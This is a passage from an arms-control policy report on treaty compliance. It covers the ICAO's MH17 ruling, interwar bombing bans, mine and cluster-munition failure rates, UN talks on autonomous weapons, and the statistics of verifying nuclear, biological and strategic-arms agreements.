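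Russia bases its legal argument on Article 89 of the convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. The Council read the article more narrowly, holding that states do not violate Article 3 bis if they use force in accordance with the UN Charter or conduct operations under the laws of war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state should not be able to escape its duties by starting a war. But he concedes that this would be difficult to apply to MH17, because Russia's legal status as an aggressor in eastern Ukraine was less clear in 2014 than after the full-scale invasion of 2022. If the court accepts Russia's interpretation, the amendment will give airliners little protection near a battlefield.

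Russia filed its written case in June 2026. Its foreign ministry complained that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. The Netherlands and Australia reply next, and a Russian official quoted in РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) expects lengthy hearings after that. The case was still pending in November, when ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported on Russia's aims. Iran has brought a similar appeal over flight 752. It accepts that its military shot the plane down by mistake but denies that the Council has jurisdiction, according to the International Court of Justice (2025).

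Russia has also lost influence in ICAO, though mainly for other reasons. It lost its Council seat in 2022, after invading Ukraine. Ryan's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reports that it won only 87 of the 93 votes it needed to return in 2025, when the Council was also concerned about interference with satellite navigation. It did not run in November 2026, according to UNN's *Russia did not even dare to run for the ICAO Council*, which cites Ukraine's foreign ministry.

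The threat to withdraw access is weaker once governments have carried it out. In 2022 Western countries closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and ordered leasing companies to take back planes leased to Russian airlines. Russia kept hundreds of them and put them on its own register while many were still registered abroad, although the Chicago Convention forbids dual registration. Its airlines had already lost most of the Western routes they might have lost for a violation.

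### Attempts to ban bombing

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, argued that balloons were too hard to steer, so their bombs would fall more or less at random and achieve little. He opposed a permanent ban because better aircraft might one day hit military targets accurately and shorten wars. As with germ weapons, the unreliability of balloons was an argument for the ban, but it also meant that governments gave up little by agreeing to it. By the time the conference met again in 1907, airships had improved, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign the renewal. Italian airmen were dropping bombs on Libya by 1911.

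The First World War showed that aircraft had military value. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, governments capped battleships but not aircraft, partly because their experts thought that any state with a large civil air fleet could convert it for war. The conference also set up a commission of lawyers, which drafted rules for air warfare in 1923. The draft, which no government ratified, prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets.

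When the World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in 1932, many people expected bombers to destroy cities in the next war. France proposed putting civil air transport under international control. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) notes that two expert commissions had agreed that limits on air forces depended on preventing the military use of civil aircraft. At the time, arming an airliner was enough to turn it into a warplane. If states had scrapped their bombers but kept their airliners, the country with the most airliners would have had the strongest bomber force.

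In July 1932 the conference adopted a resolution against bombing. A later League of Nations paper (1932) lists four kinds of measure for enforcing it, two of which concern civil aircraft. In February 1933 the British delegate, Anthony Eden, argued that abolishing air forces would require international control of civil aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the press report *Regulation of Aviation*.

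Apart from the problem of civil aircraft, governments disagreed about military aviation itself. In May 1932 the conference's Air Commission rejected, by 22 votes to seven, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive, which would have made it subject to abolition or international control, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). The Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden Germany to have an air force, so Germany would have lost little by abolition. Britain had a use for bombing in its empire, and its 1933 plan for a complete ban on bombing exempted police operations in "outlying regions". *To Abolish Bombing*, another press report, describes the uproar this caused.

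The conference's president, Arthur Henderson, tried again in 1934 with a ban that also allowed the bombing of submarines. Time reported that the French foreign minister was unimpressed. France had a large submarine fleet and bombers that could reach Berlin or Rome in under four hours. Germany had left the conference in October 1933, and the talks ended without a treaty.

The fear that airliners could be converted into bombers was reasonable, since German Junkers Ju 52 transports served as bombers in the Spanish Civil War. Conversion became less of a threat once purpose-built bombers outclassed airliners, but governments still did not ban bombers. Their military value was therefore probably the larger obstacle to a ban. The widespread fear of bombing did not lead to a ban either, because bombers would do their damage deliberately and mostly to the enemy.

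### How China adopted the safety standards

The Chicago Convention avoids the dispute over bombers because most of its rules apply only to civil aircraft. It regulates flying but does not require states to give up any aircraft, so it is better evidence about sharing safety standards than about giving up weapons. The agreements on hijackers and on shooting at airliners come closer to restraint, since they limit a government's freedom to grant asylum or defend its airspace. Both followed shocking attacks and left large exceptions.

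China is an example of a rival that came to adopt such standards. Its airlines had a series of deadly crashes in the early 1990s, but by the 2010s they were among the safest in the world. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed to China as a model when it was trying to help India improve its aviation safety. Ding discussed China's safety record with Schmidt Sciences, a research funder.

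American aviation became safer partly because the authorities protected staff who reported mistakes. In China, staff feared punishment for reporting, and Ding's early interviews suggest that the authorities responded by punishing people who failed to report. Reporting in China therefore reached a similar standard. The Marron Institute, a research centre at New York University, gives more weight to an official with a clear mandate and to China's willingness to copy rules that worked elsewhere.

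Ding's explanation for the foreign help is that a crash anywhere can damage every airline's reputation. International industry associations therefore try to improve the weakest performers, often by sharing safety data in private, where airlines can pressure each other without public embarrassment. Ding presents this as an initial hypothesis, and the associations' secrecy makes it hard to test.

The United States also had a commercial reason to help, because Chinese airlines were buying American aircraft. The agreement in the FAA's *China BASA* helps each country accept the other's aircraft approvals and maintenance monitoring. Such cooperation is also politically easier than sharing nuclear locks, since advice on maintaining an airliner reveals little about weapons.

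China has since become confident enough to act before the United States. In March 2019, after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in five months, China grounded the model two days before the FAA did. China has been less open about its own accidents. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people aboard, and three years later Chinese investigators had not published a final report.

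## Landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons

In 1996 governments set a maximum failure rate in a revised protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement that has separate protocols for different weapons and makes decisions by consensus. They have never set such a limit for nuclear or biological weapons. In 1997 many of the same governments banned anti-personnel mines altogether instead of limiting their failure rate. Negotiators later had similar arguments about cluster munitions and autonomous weapons.

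### Mines that switch themselves off

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on it or comes near, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. If a mine kills a farmer 20 years after the war, this report counts that as a failure because nobody intended the death, even though the mine worked as designed. A more reliable fuse would not have prevented the death, so the 1996 protocol limited how long a mine could go on working.

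The protocol's technical annex, printed in the treaty booklet *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, sets two limits for mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10% of the self-destruct mechanisms fail, the back-up can fail in only 1% of those mines.

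An army that scatters 10,000 such mines could therefore leave 1,000 on the ground after a month, and ten of those might still work after four months. The other 990 would still contain explosive, and a clearance team would have to treat all 1,000 as live.

The same limits apply to hand-laid mines, except in marked areas, where long-lived mines remain legal. A state could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines it had already made. Belarus made a declaration under this clause, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and China and Russia also used it. The United States had to change little to comply, because its scatterable mines already had self-destruct mechanisms.

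Those mechanisms were less reliable in war than in tests. American forces scattered more than 100,000 mines during the 1991 Gulf War. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that a contractor had found well over 1,000 of them in one sector of Kuwait, far more than the official reliability figures implied.

### The Ottawa ban

Campaigners and many governments thought the 1996 protocol was too weak. Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, so that no single country could block it. They signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997. It forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct.

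The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for the self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packs with anti-tank mines. The other negotiators refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. One objection was that a self-destructing mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is active. Another was that poorer armies would not give up old mines if richer ones could keep expensive new ones. A low failure rate after 30 days does not resolve either objection. It also does little to protect civilians if armies respond by scattering more mines.

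The convention's ban is much stricter than the 1996 protocol, and about 160 states have joined. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which have some of the world's largest armies, have never done so.

### The 1% standard for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions. Those that fail to explode, known as duds, can kill anyone who later disturbs them.

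Unexploded American cluster submunitions killed more than 20 American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2001 the US Defense Department required new submunitions to explode at least 99% of the time, and in 2008 it promised to stop using any with a dud rate above 1% after 2018. The United States, whose own troops had been among the victims, set these limits without a treaty. But in November 2017 the department dropped the deadline because replacements were not ready and commanders might need the old weapons in a major war.

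A fully loaded American rocket launcher of the 1980s carried 12 rockets with 644 submunitions each, or 7,728 in all. A 1% failure rate would leave about 77 of them unexploded on the ground, and a 10% rate would leave about 773.

| Submunitions fired | Duds at 1% | Duds at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 million | 40,000 | 400,000 |

If an army fires ten times as many submunitions because it considers them safe, a dud rate of 1% leaves as many unexploded as a rate of 10% did before. The UN estimated that Israel fired up to 4 million submunitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, mostly in the last three days of the war. It thought that up to 1 million had failed to explode, which would be a dud rate of 25%. Many of the submunitions were old American models with no self-destruct mechanism.

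Israel also used a newer submunition, the M85, which had a self-destruct mechanism. Tests had suggested a dud rate of about 1%, and the manufacturer claimed an even lower one. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern surveyed strike sites in Lebanon for the humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), their report, put the dud rate there at about 10%.

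Submunitions probably failed more often in Lebanon than in tests because the conditions were different. Testers often drop new munitions on hard, level ground, whereas those in Lebanon fell on soft soil, slopes, trees and buildings. A self-destruct mechanism may also fail for the same reason as the main fuse. For example, if it starts only after the fuse has armed, a fault in arming disables both. The gap is too large to be explained by too few tests. If the true failure rate were 10%, a trial of 300 submunitions would produce about 30 duds, and a trial with no duds would be good evidence that the rate was below about 1%.

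### Design rules instead of a dud rate

Governments had already addressed dud rates in a 2003 CCW protocol on unexploded weapons, but only through voluntary advice on making munitions more reliable. Under the protocol, whoever controls the land after a war must clear it, and the army that fired the munitions should help where feasible. An army can therefore leave much of the cost of clearing its duds to others.

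In November 2006, three months after the fighting in Lebanon, CCW members failed to agree on negotiations to ban cluster munitions, so Norway began separate talks. Its partners at first promised to ban only cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", according to the *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). That wording left room to exempt weapons with a low dud rate, which Britain, Germany and others favoured. Britain particularly wanted to keep its M85s. The findings from Lebanon made this hard to defend, and Britain gave up the weapon in May 2008.

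The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted that month, contains no permitted dud rate. It exempts a weapon only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

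An outsider with access to the weapon can check these features without knowing how often it fails. The limit on the number of submunitions also caps the harm if the safety devices don't work. At a 10% dud rate, a weapon with nine submunitions leaves about one dud, while a rocket with 644 leaves about 64.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) continued to discuss a weaker agreement. A United Nations draft (2010) would have excluded weapons that met conditions in a technical annex from the definition of cluster munitions. A draft of November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have needed a safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, or a dud rate of no more than 1%, but states could have kept using those that met neither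 requirement for up to 12 years.

The United States said that the draft's ban on older weapons would by itself remove more than 2 million of its cluster munitions from use. About 50 states still opposed the draft, and it failed. Many had joined the stricter convention and feared that a second treaty would make the remaining weapons legitimate. The record in Lebanon also gave them reason to distrust a promised failure rate of 1%. A numerical standard can help countries agree if they trust the tests behind it, but in this case the standard contributed to the disagreement.

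The United States has since cited dud rates to justify supplying weapons. When it sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, it said that their dud rate was no higher than 2.35%, well below the rate it attributed to Russian ones. The rate was still above the 1% limit that Congress had set for exports, so President Biden used a waiver. In November 2024 his administration also agreed to send anti-personnel mines and stressed that their batteries would run down within two weeks.

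### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Lithuania withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, becoming the first state to leave either that treaty or the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel landmines. Five states then left the Ottawa Convention.

| State | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Ottawa Convention | 27 December 2025 |
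| Finland | Ottawa Convention | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa Convention | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. They argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had put them in greater danger, that Russia was not bound by the same rules, and that their armies needed every means of slowing an attack. Lithuania had no cluster munitions when it left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but wanted to be able to use them. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

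These governments had come to value mines more. Dud rates were not among the main reasons they gave, and they did not argue that mines had become safer, although they promised to use them responsibly and protect civilians. They were not simply passing the risk to others, because in an invasion most of their mines would lie on their own land, where duds would endanger their own people. In the example from the first section, a state that bears all the damage gives up a weapon worth 10 units a year once its failure rate passes 5%. If the threat of invasion raises that value to 30, the state keeps the weapon until the rate passes 15%.

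The five states remain parties to the 1996 protocol, so their mines outside marked areas must still meet the limits of 10% and 1 in 1,000. The weaker agreement still binds the countries that felt most threatened, even though they left the stricter one. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in both conventions, so fear of Russia did not make withdrawal inevitable.

### How autonomous weapons can fail

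An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that its danger depends on both how often it fails and how much damage it can do before somebody corrects it. An operator who must approve each attack has a chance to stop the weapon after its first wrong choice. If nobody can stop it in time, it may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Weapons with the same software may share a flaw, so large numbers could fail at once and might even attack their own forces.

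Soldiers also make mistakes, and some deliberately kill civilians. Scharre accepts that machines may perform better than people in normal conditions, and cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could reduce civilian casualties. Russia's delegate made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons have big advantages and that there is no convincing case for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

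Both sides could be right, because one is mainly considering the average and the other the worst case. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks in each operation. Soldiers choose the wrong target 1% of the time, independently of each other. Machines make no mistakes except in one operation in 1,000, when unfamiliar conditions expose a flaw in their shared software and every attack hits the wrong target.

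| | Expected wrong targets in 1,000 operations | Wrong targets in a very bad operation |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100,000 | About 130 |
| Machines | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If autonomous weapons made a tenth as many mistakes as soldiers but made them all at once, a government that wants to reduce total civilian deaths might prefer the weapons, while one that fears an accidental war with a rival might prefer soldiers. Testing might not reveal the flaw behind these mistakes, since 100 realistic trial operations would have a 90% chance of missing it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable field error rates for autonomous weapons.

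Scharre's preferred remedy is to combine machines with human judgement. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Automation can leave people struggling to understand what a machine is doing just when they need to intervene. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, although both batteries had human operators.

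UNIDIR uses a definition of failure that includes enemy hacking and jamming, and peacetime tests would be a poor measure of how often such attacks succeed.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that a machine could hardly attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

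The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

The ban on targeting people deals with misuse as well as the failures covered by the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC warns that armed groups or criminals could acquire or modify autonomous weapons, and that governments could use them in policing. These risks could be greater if the weapons were perfectly reliable.

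### The Geneva talks

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts drew up possible rules on autonomous weapons under the CCW. The group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also either be able to deactivate autonomous weapons in good time or fit them with a self-destruct or similar mechanism. Unlike the 1996 mines protocol, the draft sets no maximum failure rate for that mechanism.

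*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January 2026 online consultation pointed out that the draft no longer included language on predictability and reliability. The language had returned by July, and the experts then argued over how strict it should be. Australia, Singapore and Britain asked for weapons to be only "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

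A maximum error rate would be harder to set for autonomous weapons than a maximum failure rate was for mines. Testers can lay 1,000 mines, wait 120 days and count how many still work. An autonomous weapon's error rate depends on its surroundings, the enemy's attempts to deceive it and its software version, so a single figure would mean little. But without an agreed figure, each government can decide for itself what performance is adequate.

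The experts agreed on a text on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

On 21 November the CCW's members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A News reports that experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

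Russia and the United States led the resistance to binding rules. Diplomats accused Russia of stalling the talks, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept and proposed taking five years. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations at once.

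The countries that resisted a new protocol on autonomous weapons include Russia and the United States, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as leading developers of the technology. Their position fits the view that military value matters more than the failure rate, but Russia also disputes the rate itself, saying that these weapons can reduce harm. China is also developing such weapons, but RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to.

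Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 members can block a binding text again in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can conclude such treaties in 15 months. A separate treaty could be stricter, but the main developers would probably not join.

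## How verification works and how accidents are told from cheating

Any treaty on autonomous weapons would need verifiers, who might wrongly accuse an honest state (a false alarm) or clear one that cheats (a missed detection). Accidents make both errors more likely, because an accident and a violation can leave the same evidence, such as sick people near a laboratory or plutonium missing from a state's records.

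### What a suspicious event proves

Suppose 100 states have agreed to a ban and ten of them secretly cheat. Each cheater has a 60% chance per year of producing a suspicious event, such as an unexplained outbreak. Such an event is stronger evidence of cheating if honest states rarely have accidents that look the same.

| Honest states that have such an accident each year | Events in the 10 cheating states | Events in the 90 honest states | Chance that an event means cheating |
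|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.9 | 87% |
| 20% | 6 | 18 | 25% |

Cheats behave the same way whether accidents are rare or common. A government that accuses every state with an event is usually right when accidents are rare, but wrong three times out of four when they are common. Once the accident rate passes 6.7%, an event is more likely to be an accident than cheating, which gives cheats a ready excuse and honest states a reason not to sign.

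Waiting for more evidence helps only slowly. At the 20% accident rate, a state that has events two years in a row has a 50% chance of being a cheat, and a third year in a row raises that to 75%. But only about two of the ten cheats would have events in all three years, and by then all ten would have had three years to advance.

Governments may also disagree about the same event because they started with different suspicions. If a hostile government starts with a 50% estimate that its rival is cheating, one event at the 20% accident rate raises that estimate to 75%, while a government that started at 10% gets only to 25%. Such hostility is common between rivals. According to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, the political scientist Robert Jervis showed that leaders generally assume the worst of each other's actions and that suspicion in one area spills into others.

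Frequent innocent events do much less damage to an agreement if experts can tell them apart from violations. Sensors record thousands of earthquakes a year, but a secret nuclear test would send out a different pattern of waves and might leak radioactive gas, and anything detected 30 kilometres down is too deep to be a bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure by the international network of about 300 stations that monitors for tests.

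### Making accidents easier to recognise

Where there are no such natural clues, governments can agree on procedures, such as notification, that separate accidents from cheating. Suppose that, at the 20% accident rate, honest states immediately report nine in ten of their accidents, while cheating states report nothing because a report would prompt a visit. An honest state then has an unreported event in only 2% of years, and the chance that an unreported event means cheating rises from 25% to 77%. The 1971 accidents agreement and the convention that followed Chernobyl both require notification, though their main purpose is to give warning.

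A state that cheats could report its violation as an accident, so outsiders need to investigate. If 25% of reported accidents are really violations, and a joint investigation clears 80% of honest states and mistakenly clears 10% of cheats, then 60% of the cases it doesn't clear are violations. Investigators have to arrive while there is still evidence to examine, but after the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk they had to wait 13 years.

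Regular reporting of minor accidents provides a baseline for judging whether a later number is unusual. If a country's laboratories normally have two incidents a year, random variation will produce six or more in only about 1.7% of years, so six would justify questions. A country planning to cheat could report imaginary accidents for years to make a later rise look normal, but those reports would also make its laboratories look unsafe.

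### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed system for detecting misuse. The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for detecting a diversion before the state can build a bomb, based on how long it would need to turn the material into a weapon. The standard goals are one month for separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

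Inspectors can't stay at every plant, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. When a seal is broken, they know which container to measure again, but the cause could be theft or an accident, such as a careless forklift driver hitting the container. A camera losing power is similarly ambiguous. Inspectors can often settle the question by remeasuring the plutonium to see whether any is missing.

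They rarely need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds *N* items and the state has falsified *d* of them. If inspectors choose *n* items at random, each falsified item has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all of them escape is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b*, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, gives

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)).

With 200 items, 10 of them falsified and *b* = 0.1, the formula gives 41.1, so inspectors have to check 42.

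| Falsified items out of 200 | Accepted chance of missing them all | Items to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 14 |
| 10 | 10% | 42 |
| 20 | 10% | 22 |
| 1 | 10% | 180 |

The number of items a state has to falsify depends on how much material each one holds. If each contains 0.8 kg of plutonium, the state has to empty ten to obtain a significant quantity (8 kg). If it instead takes half the plutonium from each of 20, inspectors are more likely to pick a falsified item, but they need an instrument precise enough to detect the missing half. If each item holds 8 kg, the state needs only one, and inspectors have to check nearly all of them.

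Sampling works best with items that inspectors can count, but a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles it in liquids and powders, and some sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. Suppose a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the typical error in its accounts is 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. If inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a missed detection, they can reliably detect only losses of about 263 kg or more from the accounts alone.

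In 2003 Japan disclosed that over 25 years its Tokai plant had recovered about 200 kg less plutonium than calculated. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and errors in the calculations. Few people suspected Japan of building a bomb, but the same discrepancy in a less trusted country could have caused a crisis. More frequent accounting and constant monitoring reduce the problem, though they can't make the measurements exact.

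### Looking for secret sites

Sampling at declared plants cannot find undeclared ones. Baker, who studied nuclear verification for lessons about limits on AI chips, finds that the older safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities because their designers focused on declared ones. Each government concerned either abandoned its weapons programme or was found out before it had a bomb. Iraq came close enough to building one to frighten policymakers into strengthening the system.

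The main result was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, since a few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal work the state never declared. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force.

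Inspectors still have to know where to look. National intelligence agencies pass them tips from spies and satellites, so the system depends partly on governments that have their own reasons for suspecting a country.

Baker finds no known major failures of the strengthened safeguards or of the strongest inspection systems for American and Russian weapons. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the record includes at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Even a system that caught three out of three attempts could have a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The record would also omit any cheating that went undetected.

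### Inspections under New START

New START required the United States and Russia to verify compliance with a numerical cap. Each side gave the other a list of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations, every six months and reported changes in between. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifying number. The treaty also forbade interference with the satellites each side used to watch the other.

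Each side could check the other's list with up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight at places such as storage sites and repair plants. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design.

Ten visits were enough to make large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a state had 400 missiles and secretly put extra warheads on 100 of them. If inspectors looked at ten missiles chosen at random, they would have about a 5% chance of missing the violation. If the state had overloaded only ten missiles, that chance would be about 77%, but so few extra warheads would hardly change the military balance. A cap of 1,550 warheads, unlike a complete ban, can tolerate small errors, and the two sides could discuss discrepancies in a joint commission before treating them as violations.

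Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

### Why germs are harder to inspect

In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts known as VEREX studied whether compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention could be verified, at the request of its parties. VEREX's *Report* (1993), which the group adopted by consensus, examines 21 possible measures, including monitoring scientific publications, satellite surveillance, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish permitted from prohibited work. Some combinations might do better, but many of the measures would first need agreed lists of agents and quantities, which were hard to draw up.

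The experts also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a small pharmaceutical plant. All three governments reported that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets. However, the trials took place in countries that wanted to show inspections could work, and neither tested whether inspectors could uncover a hidden weapons programme.

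Negotiators then spent six and a half years on a protocol that combined declarations, visits and special investigations. Its supporters hoped to make governments less confident that they could hide a violation, though they did not expect to catch every one. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes would fix it. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasons in unusual detail.

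Mahley compared biological facilities with chemical ones. Factories that make the main ingredients of chemical weapons are few, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are poisonous and corrosive. Inspectors can visit each one regularly, and an undeclared plant of this kind is itself suspicious. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and they kept changing.

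The draft would have covered only some of these sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of the sites it covered. If one site in 10,000 is making weapons, inspectors choosing sites at random have to visit 9,000 to have a 90% chance of reaching it. Even at that site, they might see only equipment that is also used to make vaccines. Mahley expected most visits to take place in the countries least likely to cheat, because they have the most biological industry.

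He also feared false alarms. A company that used its right to protect trade secrets during a visit might seem to be hiding something, and a rival could make an unfounded accusation that was expensive to refute. Visits would also put American defensive research at risk, because the United States had the largest declared biodefence programme and so the most secrets to lose. The two trial inspections weaken the argument about commercial secrets but not the one about defensive research, because neither took place at a military laboratory.

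Without the protocol, the convention relies mainly on voluntary annual declarations. Governments report on high-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. These reports could provide a baseline for judging later events. SIPRI records that by 1993 only 58 of more than 130 parties had taken part at least once, and 12 had taken part in all seven rounds. More take part today, but nobody has the authority to check what they report.

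### The American proposal of 2025 and the talks of 2026

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia quickly called the idea brilliant. The experts Fluegel cites range from enthusiastic to strongly sceptical about how much AI could help, but none expects it to solve the problem alone. AI could, for example, search public information for hints of secret programmes.

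Such a search would run into the same difficulty as judging suspicious events. Suppose 10 of 10,000 laboratories are working on weapons, and an AI system flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It would flag nine weapons laboratories and about 100 others, so a flagged laboratory would have only about an 8% chance of working on weapons. That could still be very useful for choosing where to send inspectors, but the convention has no inspectors.

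The American government has not explained how its system would work. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes an event American officials held in Geneva in December 2025, where they suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They barely mentioned verification and submitted no working paper. Russia blocked the agenda at the parties' annual meeting the same day.

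The convention's working group has been drafting recommendations, including one to create a new group to discuss compliance and verification. Its February 2026 session made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). At the August session, the United States questioned a reference to "legally-binding" measures, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to every party. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on almost all of the list of verification topics and the whole section about voluntary declarations, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

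None of this is binding until the parties accept the whole report by consensus, and Russia and Iran have objected to parts of it in recent sessions. Transfer controls are among the hardest remaining subjects, because some countries want easier access to biotechnology while others insist on their right to refuse exports, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. If it succeeds, the parties will have agreed to discuss verification further, but they will not have agreed to admit inspectors.

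### Aviation audits

Verification is easier in aviation because auditors look mainly for poor safety rather than deliberate deception. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization has checked whether governments have the laws, trained inspectors and licensing procedures they need to supervise their airlines. It publishes the results and warns other members about serious unresolved failings.

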